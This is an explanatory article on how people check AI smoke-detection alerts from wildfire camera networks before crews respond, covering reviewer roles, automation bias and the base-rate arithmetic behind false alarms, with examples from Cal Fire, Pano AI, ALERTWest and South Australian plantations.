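# Human checking of AI alerts in wildfire detection and other safety monitoring

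## What does a human reviewer do between an AI alert and an emergency response?

In human checking of AI alerts, a person examines an automated warning before anyone acts on it. Fire agencies and electric utilities check alerts from cameras that scan hillsides for smoke. Hospitals check alerts from patient monitors and scan-reading software, and companies check alerts from software that looks for intruders in their computer networks. A *detector* is the automated system that scans images, signals or records and computes whether to raise an alert. An *alert* is the detector's message that the event it looks for may be happening. A *reviewer* is the person who checks the alert, such as an analyst, dispatcher, watchstander or nurse.

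### One alert, from camera to crew

*Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) describes how human analysts checked an AI alert in Arizona's Coconino National Forest. One afternoon in March 2026, software flagged something resembling smoke on a camera feed. The analysts confirmed it was not a cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forest service and its largest electric utility. Crews reached the blaze, the Diamond Fire, and contained it before it passed seven acres.

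The process starts with images from cameras, which in California's statewide network sweep a full circle about every two minutes and take twelve frames per sweep (Burke, 2026, *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*). A camera therefore captures any one slope only every couple of minutes. The network misses some slopes entirely because cameras cannot see through mountains, and a fire at the bottom of a canyon stays out of view, according to fire-weather researcher Craig Clements, quoted in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* (Rogers).

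A common type of detector draws boxes around patches of the image that resemble smoke or flame and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. The monitoring system needs one decision per image, so it combines these confidences into a single score and raises an alert if the score reaches a *threshold*. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compares several ways of combining them. The standard rule takes the highest confidence in the image. Another rule, called noisy-OR, combines the three highest confidences, c₁, c₂ and c₃, into the score 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃), so that weak boxes can add up.

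If an image has two boxes, each at 0.4, the standard highest-confidence rule gives 0.4, while noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. At a threshold of 0.5, only noisy-OR produces an alert. The reviewer may never learn which rule is in use. Some systems also run an automatic cross-check at this point. *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026) describes one in California that compares camera angles and works out the location before it sends an alert.

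The reviewer usually sees the image with a box drawn on it. In KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires faster*, an intelligence officer at a California operations centre pointed to a small red box and said that it "needs a second set of eyes". ALERTCalifornia, the University of California programme that runs the cameras, adds a percentage of certainty and an estimated location. Sandireddy warns that detectors' confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 80% does not necessarily mean that eight in ten such alerts are fires, and it can mean different things from different models.

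The next step is *verification*, in which the reviewer decides whether to confirm the alert, dismiss it or keep watching. Much of the work is ruling out look-alikes. Scientific American describes experts comparing each detection with camera footage to tell smoke from fog, dust or cloud. The head of Pano AI, a company that sells camera detection, told Interlochen Public Radio (2026) that a suspected column of smoke in Colorado turned out to be a snow blower. If the first image is inconclusive, the reviewer can zoom in, turn to another camera, consult heat-detecting satellites or ask someone on the ground.

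After a fire is confirmed, someone still has to decide how to respond, which the detector doesn't do. Patrick Roberts, a researcher at the think tank RAND, described the remaining decisions to Pineda and Peterson: whether to send help at once or monitor the fire, where to send help, and whether to consider evacuation.

Verification and dispatch may well overlap, with a reviewer still checking the image while an engine gets ready to leave. Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) reports that people review alerts before crews deploy, and Rogers gives the same order for California. But in *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires* (Tracy, 2026), a chief at Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, says that when a detection comes in, "we're already starting the process of sending resources." The remark doesn't make clear whether someone has looked at the image by then.

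### The four possible outcomes

At any moment there is either an event or no event, and either an alert or no alert. That gives four cases.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Event is happening** | Hit | Miss |
| **Event is not happening** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct rejection |

A *miss* can also arise later in the chain, when the detector raises a true alert and the reviewer dismisses it. The usual measures of a detector are ratios of the counts in the table:

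- *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of real events that the detector catches: hits divided by hits plus misses.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert: false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections. It means little without its unit. A rate that looks tiny per image can be a nuisance per day, because one camera takes thousands of images a day.
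- *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are true: hits divided by hits plus false alarms.
- *Negative predictive value* is the same idea applied to silence: the share of non-alerts that are correct.
- The *base rate* is how common the real event is among everything the detector examines. When it is very low, most alerts can be false even from a good detector.

All of these depend on what counts as "the event". Smoke from a prescribed burn, which a land manager has lit on purpose, is real smoke but not an emergency. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false alarms, which are incorrect, from nuisance alarms, which may be correct but are useless to the person who receives them. An alert about the prescribed burn would count as a hit for the smoke detector but a nuisance alarm for the dispatcher.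 The definition of an event also affects test data. One of the "misses" that Sandireddy examined was a white plume from a power plant's cooling towers, which the dataset counts as smoke.

Lowering the alert threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct rejections into false alarms. Designers of safety systems usually prefer to err on the side of alerting. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach and attribute the large number of false alarms in almost every safety-related workplace to it.

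### Filter, parallel watcher, final decision-maker

The phrase "a human checks every alert" covers at least three different jobs.

A *filter* sees only what the detector flags. Pano AI's analysts fill this role. The company's *Pano Rapid Detect* promises human review of every detection, with only confirmed incidents sent to the customer. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023) describes a similar design, in which the camera, or a small computer attached to it, sends suspicious video segments to a central platform. Staff on duty verify the segments, and the platform then texts or calls field personnel so they can investigate on site. The designers accept some false alarms in exchange for high sensitivity, and acknowledge that more false alarms mean more work for the staff.

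A *parallel watcher* checks alerts and also watches the raw feed, or the landscape itself. UC San Diego Magazine's *High Alert* (2023) describes California's watchstanders this way: they monitor the cameras in their region, and the software alerts them when it finds an anomaly. The lookouts who still staff a few hundred American fire towers do the same kind of watching without a detector. *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control* (Callaway, 2026) portrays them at work. The label needs a little care, because a person with access to every feed may look at very few of them unprompted. A Cal Fire battalion chief told KESQ that the state has far too many cameras for people to watch them all.

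A *final decision-maker* weighs the alert against other information, such as emergency calls, aircraft sightings and the weather, and commits resources. In KTVU's *Cal Fire tests AI program for fighting wildfires*, a fire chief gives this job to "a trained fire captain, or a trained communications operator".

One person can hold more than one of these jobs. A dispatcher on a night shift, for example, might both verify an alert and send the engine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, notes more generally that such labels describe roles rather than individuals.

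A reviewer who only filters alerts cannot recover a fire the detector missed, because that fire never appears on the screen. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of real fires and the reviewer confirms a share *r* of the true alerts. The share of fires reported to a crew is then *s* × *r*, which cannot exceed *s* because *r* is at most 1. The reviewer can still reduce false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly confirms only a small share of them, nearly all are removed before they reach a crew.

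If a person watches the cameras in parallel with the detector and finds a share *w* of the fires it missed, the total becomes *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *w*. If nobody is really looking, *w* is close to zero. Watching the same camera also does not help with a fire hidden in a canyon. Only a source outside the camera network can report that fire, which is a reason for the final decision-maker to take phone calls too.

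A filter helps indirectly with misses. Because a reviewer removes false alarms, the operator can set a lower threshold, which raises *s*. But no threshold can recover an image that the detector scores at zero. Some of the fire and smoke images in Sandireddy's test had that score because the detector drew no box on them, even with the cut-off for boxes set close to zero.

### The same chain outside wildfire

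In a hospital, software may mark a suspected bleed on a head scan, and a radiologist reads the scan before anyone treats the patient. In a security operations centre, which defends an organisation's networks, software flags an unusual login and an analyst investigates before locking the account or disconnecting the machine. Weapon detection software flags a possible gun in a video frame, and a reviewer examines the frame before calling the police or locking down a building. In gunshot detection, microphones pick up a bang, and a reviewer listens to the recording to rule out fireworks or a backfiring engine before officers get the location.

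### Trusting the detector too much or too little

Reviewers can rely on an alert system too much or too little. *Over-reliance* means trusting the system when it raises a false alert or misses a real event, even though the available evidence would have revealed the error. For example, a dispatcher might send an engine to a dust cloud that the system flagged as smoke, when a second camera plainly showed a tractor. This is often due to *automation bias*, the tendency to give automated output more weight than contrary evidence. *Under-reliance* means ignoring, delaying or switching off alerts that deserve a response, as when a reviewer who has dismissed fog all morning dismisses a real smoke plume at noon.

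In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer gave researchers terms for the different ways people respond to alerts and to silence. *Compliance* is acting on an alert. *Reliance*, or more clearly *reliance on silence*, is treating the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. A reviewer who only filters alerts has to rely on silence, because the job provides nothing to check it against. If trusting the silence is a mistake, whoever designed the job is responsible.

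False alarms can make people trust a system's silence less, even when that silence is just as accurate. In theory the two behaviours should be independent, with compliance depending on precision and reliance on silence depending on negative predictive value. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had sixty students search blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red or green cue to indicate whether it was there. Students whose red cues were more often false also stopped relying on the green cues, although these were as accurate as the comparison group's. Less accurate green cues did not change compliance with the red ones. The target appeared in half of all trials, and the students learned after each one whether they had been right. Neither is true for a fire dispatcher, so the study shows that false alarms can reduce trust in silence, but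 not how much they do so at work.

That spillover is one reason why fixing one failure can worsen the other. People who don't trust a detector to catch everything keep looking for themselves. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions an earlier experiment in which participants who ignored an unreliable warning system suffered less when the system missed a hazard. If an agency gets rid of most false alarms, its reviewers will probably respond more readily to alerts, but they may also stop glancing at the raw feed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research showing that complacency, meaning too little monitoring followed by failures, is more likely with highly reliable systems. If the agency removed the false alarms by raising the threshold, the detector will also miss more fires just when fewer people are looking for them.

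Instructions to reviewers have a similar problem. Signal detection theory, the source of the two-by-two table, separates how well someone can tell an event from a non-event from how much evidence they want before saying yes. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical or more trusting changes only how much evidence they want. More sceptical reviewers dismiss more dust but also more smoke, and more trusting reviewers confirm more of both. Gaube and colleagues set a harder goal, *appropriate reliance*, which means overriding the detector when it is wrong and trusting it when it is right. To do that, a reviewer needs better evidence, such as a second camera angle or the next sweep of images, but waiting for it gives a real fire more time to grow.

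## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is accurate?

A smoke detector on a camera network examines an enormous number of harmless images for every one that shows a new fire. If it wrongly flags even a tiny share of the harmless ones, false alerts can outnumber real ones.

### The arithmetic

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains the effect with a medical test. One person in 10,000 has a certain disease, and the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If a million people take it, 100 of them are ill, and 99 of those test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are correct, so someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

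Most people guess much higher, and Axelsson says the answer surprised him too. Ignoring how rare the disease is in this way is called the *base-rate fallacy*.

The same steps give a general formula. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Among *N* cases there are *N* × *b* real events, which produce *N* × *b* × *s* hits. The remaining *N* × (1 − *b*) cases are harmless and produce *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* false alarms. Precision is hits divided by all alerts, and *N* cancels out:

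precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. When events are rare, 1 − *b* is close to 1, so precision depends on how *f* compares with *s* × *b*. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate, even if the detector catches every event. In the medical example, the false-positive rate was a hundred times the base rate.

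Better sensitivity doesn't improve precision much. Raising sensitivity from 50% to 100% can at most double the precision, whereas the false-positive rate can differ between detectors by a factor of a thousand.

### Ten million images a day

California's network has about 1,200 cameras, each taking twelve images every two minutes. That comes to a little over 10 million images a day (1,200 × 12 × 720), which matches the figure Falko Kuester, one of the network's leaders, gave in WHQR's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026). A Cal Fire intelligence chief says in Axis Communications' *Fighting damaging wildfires with smart technology* that the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025, or about ten a day.

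The table shows what three false-positive rates would mean at that scale. The rates are illustrative, not measurements of California's detector. The calculation assumes that the detector raises exactly one alert for each of the ten fires and that every false flag reaches a reviewer as a separate alert.

| False-positive rate per image | False flags per day | Real fires per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
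| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | 10 | 50% |

A detector in the middle row is right about 99,999 of every 100,000 harmless images, and ten of its eleven alerts are still false.

The inputs are rough. Mori puts the number of images processed at more than 7 million a day, and the network's director told Axis Communications that a camera captures six frames per rotation, not twelve. With half as many images, the middle row would have 50 false flags and a precision of 17%. The number of fires is also uncertain. According to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*, the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in Cal Fire's jurisdiction in 2024. That is fewer than five a day, and it makes "finds every fire" a generous assumption. With five fires a day instead of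 ten, precision in the middle row would drop to about 5%. These corrections are all much smaller than the gaps between the rows.

NVIDIA's *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California*, a vendor's blog post written when the real system was new, reports that the system detected between 50 and 300 events a day. If about ten of those were fires, its precision was between 3% and 20%, which is close to the middle row. This is a rough guess, because the post doesn't define an event, and some of the events may have been real smoke from planned burns.

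Some of the imbalance comes from the fail-safe approach. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) reports that detection systems are generally tuned to produce far more false positives than false negatives.

### Why published accuracy misleads

Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless for judging these detectors, because a program that never raised an alert would be right about all but a few of the day's 10 million images.

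Researchers usually report better measures than that, but they calculate them on collections of images in which smoke is common. Sandireddy tested two small detectors on a public collection called D-Fire. Both gave a randomly chosen fire or smoke image a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99% of the time. With thresholds set to miss about 5% of the fire and smoke images, they flagged between 1.2% and 3.0% of the harmless ones, depending on the detector and the scoring rule.

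D-Fire's test set has 4,306 images, and only 2,005 of them show no smoke or fire, according to *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026). If a detector caught 95% of the smoke and fire in this set and flagged 2.3% of the harmless images, 98% of its alerts would be correct. At the same rates on California's 10 million images a day, it would raise 230,000 false alerts daily, and only about one alert in 24,000 would be for a fire.

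That second figure is probably too pessimistic. Many of D-Fire's harmless images show scenes that look like fire or smoke, and a clear hillside at noon is much easier to classify, so the false-positive rate on the test set is probably higher than it would be in a real network. Precision on the test set is also higher than it would be in a real network, because so many of the test images contain smoke.

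Smoke is also common in datasets other than D-Fire. It appears in about 72% of the frames that Nagaraja, Zhao and Bartos assembled to train and test their detectors in *Scalable Automated Video Labeling for Early Wildfire Smoke Detection*, and in 89% of the images that Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024) collected in *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*. Lostanlen and colleagues also tried detectors on other groups' test sets. One detector had a precision of 98% on a set where 95% of the images showed smoke, and 42% on a set where 29% did. The base rate doesn't explain the whole difference, because the second set consisted of images that had caused trouble for an earlier detector.

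Small test sets also cannot show that a detector's false-positive rate is very low. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 112 frames with smoke and 112 without, and found false-positive rates from zero to 6%. A model with a true rate of 1% would make no mistakes on the 112 smoke-free frames about one time in three. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector errs on fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless images, a tester would need to run it on about 300,000 of them without a single false positive.

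Then there is the matter of units. Govil, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning*, ran their detector live on 65 cameras in Southern California for nine days in October 2019. The software cut each image into small overlapping squares and scored each square separately. It sent out 494 notifications, of which 103 showed smoke from real fires. The other 391 can appear as a tiny error rate or a terrible one:

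| Unit | Number examined | False notifications per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Square of an image | 13.6 million | 1 in 35,000 |
| Whole image | 184,160 | 1 in 470 |
| Camera-day | 585 | 2 in 3 |
| Notification | 494 | 4 in 5 |

The bottom row shows the share of alerts that are false, or one minus precision, which people often confuse with the false-positive rate. On a deliberately difficult test set of 100 smoke images and 150 others, 91% of the images that the same project's detector flagged showed smoke, compared with 21% in live use.

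Comparisons between systems can go wrong for the same reason. Govil and colleagues reported 0.66 false detections per camera per day and judged their system at least ten times better than ForestWatch, a commercial system reported to produce 10 to 30 a day in an Alberta trial. But their 65 cameras together produced 43 false detections a day. They don't say how many cameras the Alberta figure covers, so it is unclear which system produced fewer false detections per camera.

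Test results can sometimes be converted into false alerts per day. Nagaraja and colleagues tested two detectors on 144 videos of fires starting, each 80 minutes long. Their abstract reports no false positives on these videos, but their results table lists false detections in four videos for one detector and ten for the other. The videos total eight camera-days, so the first detector made at least one false detection every two days and the second at least a little over one a day. Across 1,200 cameras, that would be at least about 600 or 1,500 a day. This extrapolation is shaky because every video comes from a place and day on which a fire broke out. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that future deployments report alerts per day per 100 cameras, which would be far more useful to an agency than precision on a test set.

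Longer stretches of footage also give a detector more chances to be wrong. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, the unfiltered detector flagged 19% of harmless still images but 52% of harmless video clips. The clips came from a different collection, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a higher rate for clips when any single frame can set off the alarm. Requiring the signal to persist over time reduced the rate for clips to 4%.

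### Fog, dust and steam

The smoke that matters most for early detection is pale, soft-edged and partly transparent. Fog and low cloud look much the same and are common causes of false detections. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) also lists smoke from factory chimneys, and WHQR also lists columns of dust. The highest-scoring false alarms in Sandireddy's test included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm lamp on a bedroom wall.

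Steam is a particular problem in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, where a geothermal field called the Geysers sends up white plumes. According to Government Technology, the software had to be trained not to report them. Developers know where to expect this steam because the Geysers stay in one place, whereas fog moves around.

A few false alarms may be real smoke that was never labelled. Some in Sandireddy's test were small spots near the horizon on hillside cameras, and he could not tell whether they were distant smoke. In another collection, whose labels no person had checked, Lostanlen and colleagues found frames where their detector had marked smoke before the smoke labels began.

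False alarms come in bursts because most of their causes are weather and light. Suppose a fog bank stays in view of 20 cameras for an hour. Each camera makes 30 sweeps in that time, and if three of the twelve frames in each sweep contain fog, the network takes 1,800 foggy images. A detector that flags one in ten of them produces 180 false flags in an hour, which is more than the middle row of the California table shows for a whole day.

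An average rate of 1 in 100,000 can describe a network that produces few false alerts most of the time and a great many on some mornings. In the tests by Nagaraja and colleagues, false detections correlated with cloud cover at 0.46 for the more sensitive of the two detectors and 0.22 for the more conservative one. These simple correlations don't account for season or time of day.

Govil and colleagues noticed that parts of some cameras' views scored high at the same hour each day, probably because of fog, reflected sunlight, smog or haze. They raised the score required for an alert wherever this had happened in the previous three days, which cut false positives by 30%.

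A single precision figure for a network hides a lot of variation. An alert on a clear afternoon may well be more likely real than false, while an alert from the same camera in morning fog may be almost worthless. A reviewer who knows the local weather has information that the detector's score may not include.

### Axelsson's argument and its limits

Computer security faced this problem long before the current wildfire cameras. Axelsson imagined a network of a few dozen workstations that writes a million log records a day. Each day there are two attempted intrusions, and each leaves traces in about ten records. So about 20 records in a million are signs of an attack, a base rate of about 1 in 50,000.

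Even with perfect sensitivity, only two-thirds of alarms are genuine at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If sensitivity drops to 70%, the share falls to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, with roughly 100 false alarms a day against two real intrusions. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He argued that designers should judge a false-positive rate against the number of intrusions they expect. In published test results, he found that several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his requirement, though a few came close to meeting it.

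He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more log records without attracting proportionally more attacks. Similarly, an additional camera that overlaps with existing ones produces more than 8,000 images a day but may not capture any fires that the others miss.

The same arithmetic means that even a poor detector is almost always right when it raises no alert, because new fires are rare. If ten images in 10 million show a new fire and the detector misses half of them, more than 99.9999% of the images it doesn't flag still show no new fire. That percentage is almost useless for judging how well the detector finds fires.

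Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were assumptions, that he treated all intrusions as one kind of event, and that he chose ten records as the unit for convenience. He thought proving that detectors could never meet his standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

Low precision also doesn't have to mean an unmanageable workload. The 110 daily alerts in the middle row of the California table come to about five for each of Cal Fire's 21 command centres. Axelsson would reply that staff soon learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, even when they have time to check them all. He noted, however, that nobody had yet tested this in intrusion detection.

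One way designers can reduce false alerts is to group images into events. After the system built by Govil and colleagues sends a notification, it sends no more from that camera until an hour has passed without detectable smoke. If the 100 false flags in the California example came from 20 patches of fog and dust, grouping them would leave 20 false alerts against ten fires, and precision would rise from 9% to 33%.

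The gain is that large only because the example already counts each fire once. A fire that burns for an hour can appear in 30 sweeps from a single camera, and counting each sweep as a separate true alert would make precision look excellent without helping anyone. Axelsson's own grouping made no difference because he also grouped harmless records into tens, which left the base rate the same. If a whole camera stops sending alerts after one notification, a second fire in its view may go unreported.

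Grouping makes sensitivity look better too, and with more justification. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* reports that when its detector missed a plume in one image, it usually caught the plume in a later image, after the smoke had grown. A miss in one image may therefore only delay detection of the fire.

Checking an alert against its context acts as a second test, so Bayes' rule can be applied again, this time to a group in which fires are no longer rare. In the middle row, a reviewer faces ten fires among 110 alerts. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. That leaves nine fires and five false alarms, so 64% of the confirmed alerts are real. With the same 5% error rate, a reviewer working through the raw images would wrongly report half a million fires a day.

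A second camera can serve as the second test, but only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first camera's. Two cameras pointed at the same fog bank are likely to make the same mistake, and a reviewer who sees only the original picture is likely to make it too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before responding to a signal as another way to gather evidence.

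An agency can also raise the base rate by concentrating on risky places and hours. Pineda and Peterson report that agencies mostly use the technology in high-risk areas with few residents. Govil and colleagues scanned each camera once a minute on days of peak fire danger and less often when the danger was low. Suppose a third of the camera-hours in the California example contain eight of the ten fires. Watching only those hours would miss the other two fires, but it would cut the false flags from 100 to about 33 and raise precision from 9% to about 19%, provided the risky hours are no foggier or dustier than the rest.

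## How do wildfire agencies and camera companies check AI alerts?

Some fire agencies have their own dispatch staff check camera alerts. Others buy cameras from a company whose analysts check each alert before the agency sees it. The choice affects how well the reviewer knows the terrain and whether the person who confirms a fire can also send an engine.

### Cal Fire's command centres

Alerts from the ALERTCalifornia cameras go to all 21 of Cal Fire's emergency command centres. Heydenfeldt (2025) reports in *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* that the alerts reach duty officers and the command-centre staff who dispatch crews and equipment. Phillip SeLegue, Cal Fire's intelligence chief, told Heydenfeldt that trained personnel review and validate every alert.

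Regional intelligence centres also receive alerts. Government Technology's *California's High-Tech Approach to Preventing Wildfires* describes the one in Riverside, where at least one person is on duty around the clock. Staff get alerts by text message, automated phone call and on-screen message. The two battalion chiefs on shift had worked on fire engines and hand crews before, rather than in technical jobs. Their monitors also showed weather, maps, satellite radar and internal messages. When staff decide that an alert is a fire, the local fire department gets its GPS coordinates, and software simulates how the fire might spread.

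Field commanders hear about an alert only after someone has checked it. The Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* describes a battalion chief who woke just before 3 a.m. to a text saying that an anomaly "has been confirmed in your area of interest". Crews found a fire on Mount Laguna in San Diego County and put it out when it measured ten feet by ten feet.

There may be two checks before that text goes out. In KESQ's account, the software first alerts "a team", which KESQ doesn't identify. Detections that could be fires are then labelled anomalies and reported to dispatch and intelligence centres, where a person works out each one's location and decides whether it looks like a fire.

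SeLegue has described the job in two ways. In Good Morning America's *Artificial intelligence has 'revolutionized' modern firefighting*, he said that command-centre staff monitor the cameras every day as well as receiving AI detections, which would mean they watch for fires alongside the AI. But he told the Los Angeles Times that staff used to watch a few high-danger areas constantly and now need to check the screen only after the AI has flagged something. If that is closer to normal practice, the staff mostly filter the AI's alerts, and someone has to phone in any fire the detector misses.

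Because the reviewers work in a dispatch centre, they can act on an alert as well as confirm or reject it. According to Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025), a command centre that sees a large fire on camera can add resources to the dispatch. Staff also use the cameras to check reports from people. A fire captain in Santa Barbara told Heydenfeldt about a caller who thought a boat was burning off the coast. His team checked the cameras and saw only a thick marine layer, which the detector had not flagged.

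The reviewer's answer also serves as training data. Neal Driscoll, who directs ALERTCalifornia, told the Los Angeles Times that the software learns each time an official confirms a fire. If a reviewer answers incorrectly, the software presumably learns from that error too.

### Pano AI's central analysts

Pano AI runs a single intelligence centre for customers in the United States, Canada and Australia. Its chief executive, Sonia Kastner, told WHQR that the company has a person check every alert because false alarms are the last thing a crew wants while fighting other fires. Besides the camera footage, the system draws on satellite data and information from emergency services. Once the analysts have verified a fire, they send the alert by text and e-mail, Kastner explained in Scientific American's *Can AI stop wildfires before they start?*

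Pano's analysts cannot dispatch anyone. They send their message to a fire agency, forestry business or utility, where someone has to read it and decide what to do. At Arizona Public Service, the state's largest utility, this can include deciding whether to turn off a power line. The handover adds a step that Cal Fire avoids when staff in the same room verify alerts and dispatch crews.

A small network may have little choice, because paying people to work all night for a few cameras would make little sense. Arizona's fire agency, for example, has only seven cameras of its own. Pineda and Peterson report that Pano charges about $50,000 a year per camera, including fire-risk analysis and the round-the-clock centre. At that price, a year's service would cost about $3.6 million for the 71 cameras that Arizona Public Service planned to have by the end of summer 2026, and about $6.3 million for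 the 126 that Xcel Energy has installed in Colorado. Because the fee covers the whole service, the cost of the human check can't be worked out from it.

Cal Fire's check has no separate price either, because the staff who review alerts also have other duties. The agency contributed at least $24 million to expanding the camera network between 2019 and 2024, according to Rogers, and utilities and other partners supplied equipment and sites.

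Pano says its technology detected 725 US wildfires in 2025. The company doesn't give the total number of fires within view of its cameras alongside this count, so readers can't calculate a detection rate from it.

An Arizona Public Service meteorologist told Pineda and Peterson that Pano's alerts arrive about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average. The company's forestry director told Scientific American that the alerts consistently arrive before callers' reports, sometimes by "10 to 15 to 25 minutes". Neither explained how the company counts fires that a caller reported first, or fires that nobody called about. Leaving out the fires that callers reported first would make the average lead look longer.

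### ALERTWest and the question of who checks first

ALERTWest is a subsidiary of DigitalPath, the company that developed the detector for California's network. About 1,800 cameras operate through its platform, according to Axios. Public descriptions of its service differ on whether a person sees an alert before the customer does.

In Alberta, ALERTWest staff review a detection before the company alerts utilities and fire agencies, Gerow (2026) reports in *AI Powered Cameras Look to Battle Alberta's Wildfires*. The utility AltaLink has 17 cameras along its power lines, which its employees used to monitor by eye, and in 2026 it began testing the AI at two locations in the Rocky Mountains. AltaLink may check the alerts again, because Gerow also writes, in a passage about the utility's own monitoring, that the system sends alerts "to staff for verification".

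Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility for much of northern and central California, seems to work differently, with alerts going out before a person checks them. *The Science Behind Wildfire Safety* (McCarthy, 2025), a post on the utility's website, says that more than 600 ALERTWest cameras send automated alerts within seconds of detecting smoke or fire. A person could hardly examine the image, check a second camera and reach a decision in that time. The post doesn't mention a reviewer, but its author is a student who covers wildfires on social media, and he may have left that step out.

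A photo caption in Scientific American describes analysts at PG&E's Hazard Awareness Warning Center in San Ramon who verify threats before dispatching crews. The caption concerns alerts from ALERTCalifornia, but the same analysts probably check ALERTWest's alerts too. Most likely, ALERTWest's software alerts PG&E directly and PG&E's analysts verify the alerts, whereas in Alberta ALERTWest's staff verify them first. No public statement from ALERTWest or PG&E seems to confirm this or rule it out.

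Either arrangement would fit the statement in Axios that people review alerts before crews deploy, but a customer who receives unchecked alerts needs someone on duty to check them whenever they arrive.

### Australian plantations

*High-tech network supports early bushfire responses*, from South Australia's primary industries department (PIRSA), describes eight Pano AI cameras in the Green Triangle, a timber-growing region on the border between South Australia and Victoria. The state government invested A$2.35 million in the cameras in 2023. The Green Triangle Fire Alliance, a group of forestry interests, manages them and seven more on the Victorian side. A human analyst uses the cameras and satellite technology to review the alerts, and the results go to industry and emergency services. PIRSA doesn't say who employs the analyst.

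The South Australian cameras have detected 87 unplanned fires: 25 in the 2023–24 fire season, 50 in 2024–25 and 12 in 2025–26. Lightning started most of them, so the fall from 50 to 12 may reflect the weather more than the detector. The average is fewer than four fires per camera per season, so an analyst seldom sees a real fire from any one camera. The investment comes to about A$27,000 per fire detected, but this figure is rough because PIRSA doesn't say how many years of service the money covers.

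Some of the Victorian cameras stand on fire towers. PIRSA doesn't say whether people still staff those towers, or how many of the 87 fires a lookout or a caller had already reported.

The arrangements compare as follows.

| Network | Who checks | What they see | What they can do | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal Fire | Command-centre and intelligence staff | Flagged image, other cameras, weather, satellite data | Confirm, dispatch, add resources | Fire crews and local departments |
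| Pano AI | The company's analysts | Flagged image, footage, satellite data, emergency-service information | Confirm and notify | Agencies, utilities, forestry businesses |
| ALERTWest in Alberta | The company's staff, perhaps AltaLink's too | Flagged image; other tools not described | Confirm and notify | AltaLink and fire agencies |
| ALERTWest at PG&E | Probably PG&E's analysts | Camera feeds and a map | Confirm, dispatch crews | PG&E crews |
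| Green Triangle | An analyst, employer not stated | Cameras and satellite data | Confirm; other powers not described | Forestry industry and emergency services |

### Tools for telling smoke from everything else

The quickest way to check an alert is to zoom in with a camera. Sites in Santa Barbara County usually have two cameras, one that sweeps a full circle and one that stays pointed at a high-risk area, so staff can often look closer without stopping the sweep. Many agencies share California's cameras, and a banner under each feed shows who last moved the camera, which Axis Communications says helps prevent several people from steering it at once.

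A reviewer can also check earlier images. California's system offers time-lapse histories, according to the Qualcomm Institute's *AI Fire-Detection Tool Honored with "Innovations in Networking" Award by CENIC*. Smoke tends to rise from one spot and grow, while a dust cloud may follow a vehicle and fog may have been in the valley since dawn. Checking earlier frames takes seconds, while waiting for the next sweep takes two minutes.

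A second camera at a different site shows the suspected smoke against a different background and helps staff locate it. One camera gives a direction but not a distance. If both cameras show the same plume, staff can use *triangulation*: they draw a line from each site, and the fire is where the lines cross. The result is an estimate, because an error of one degree shifts a line by about half a mile at a distance of 30 miles. Two cameras on the same tower don't work for this because their lines nearly coincide.

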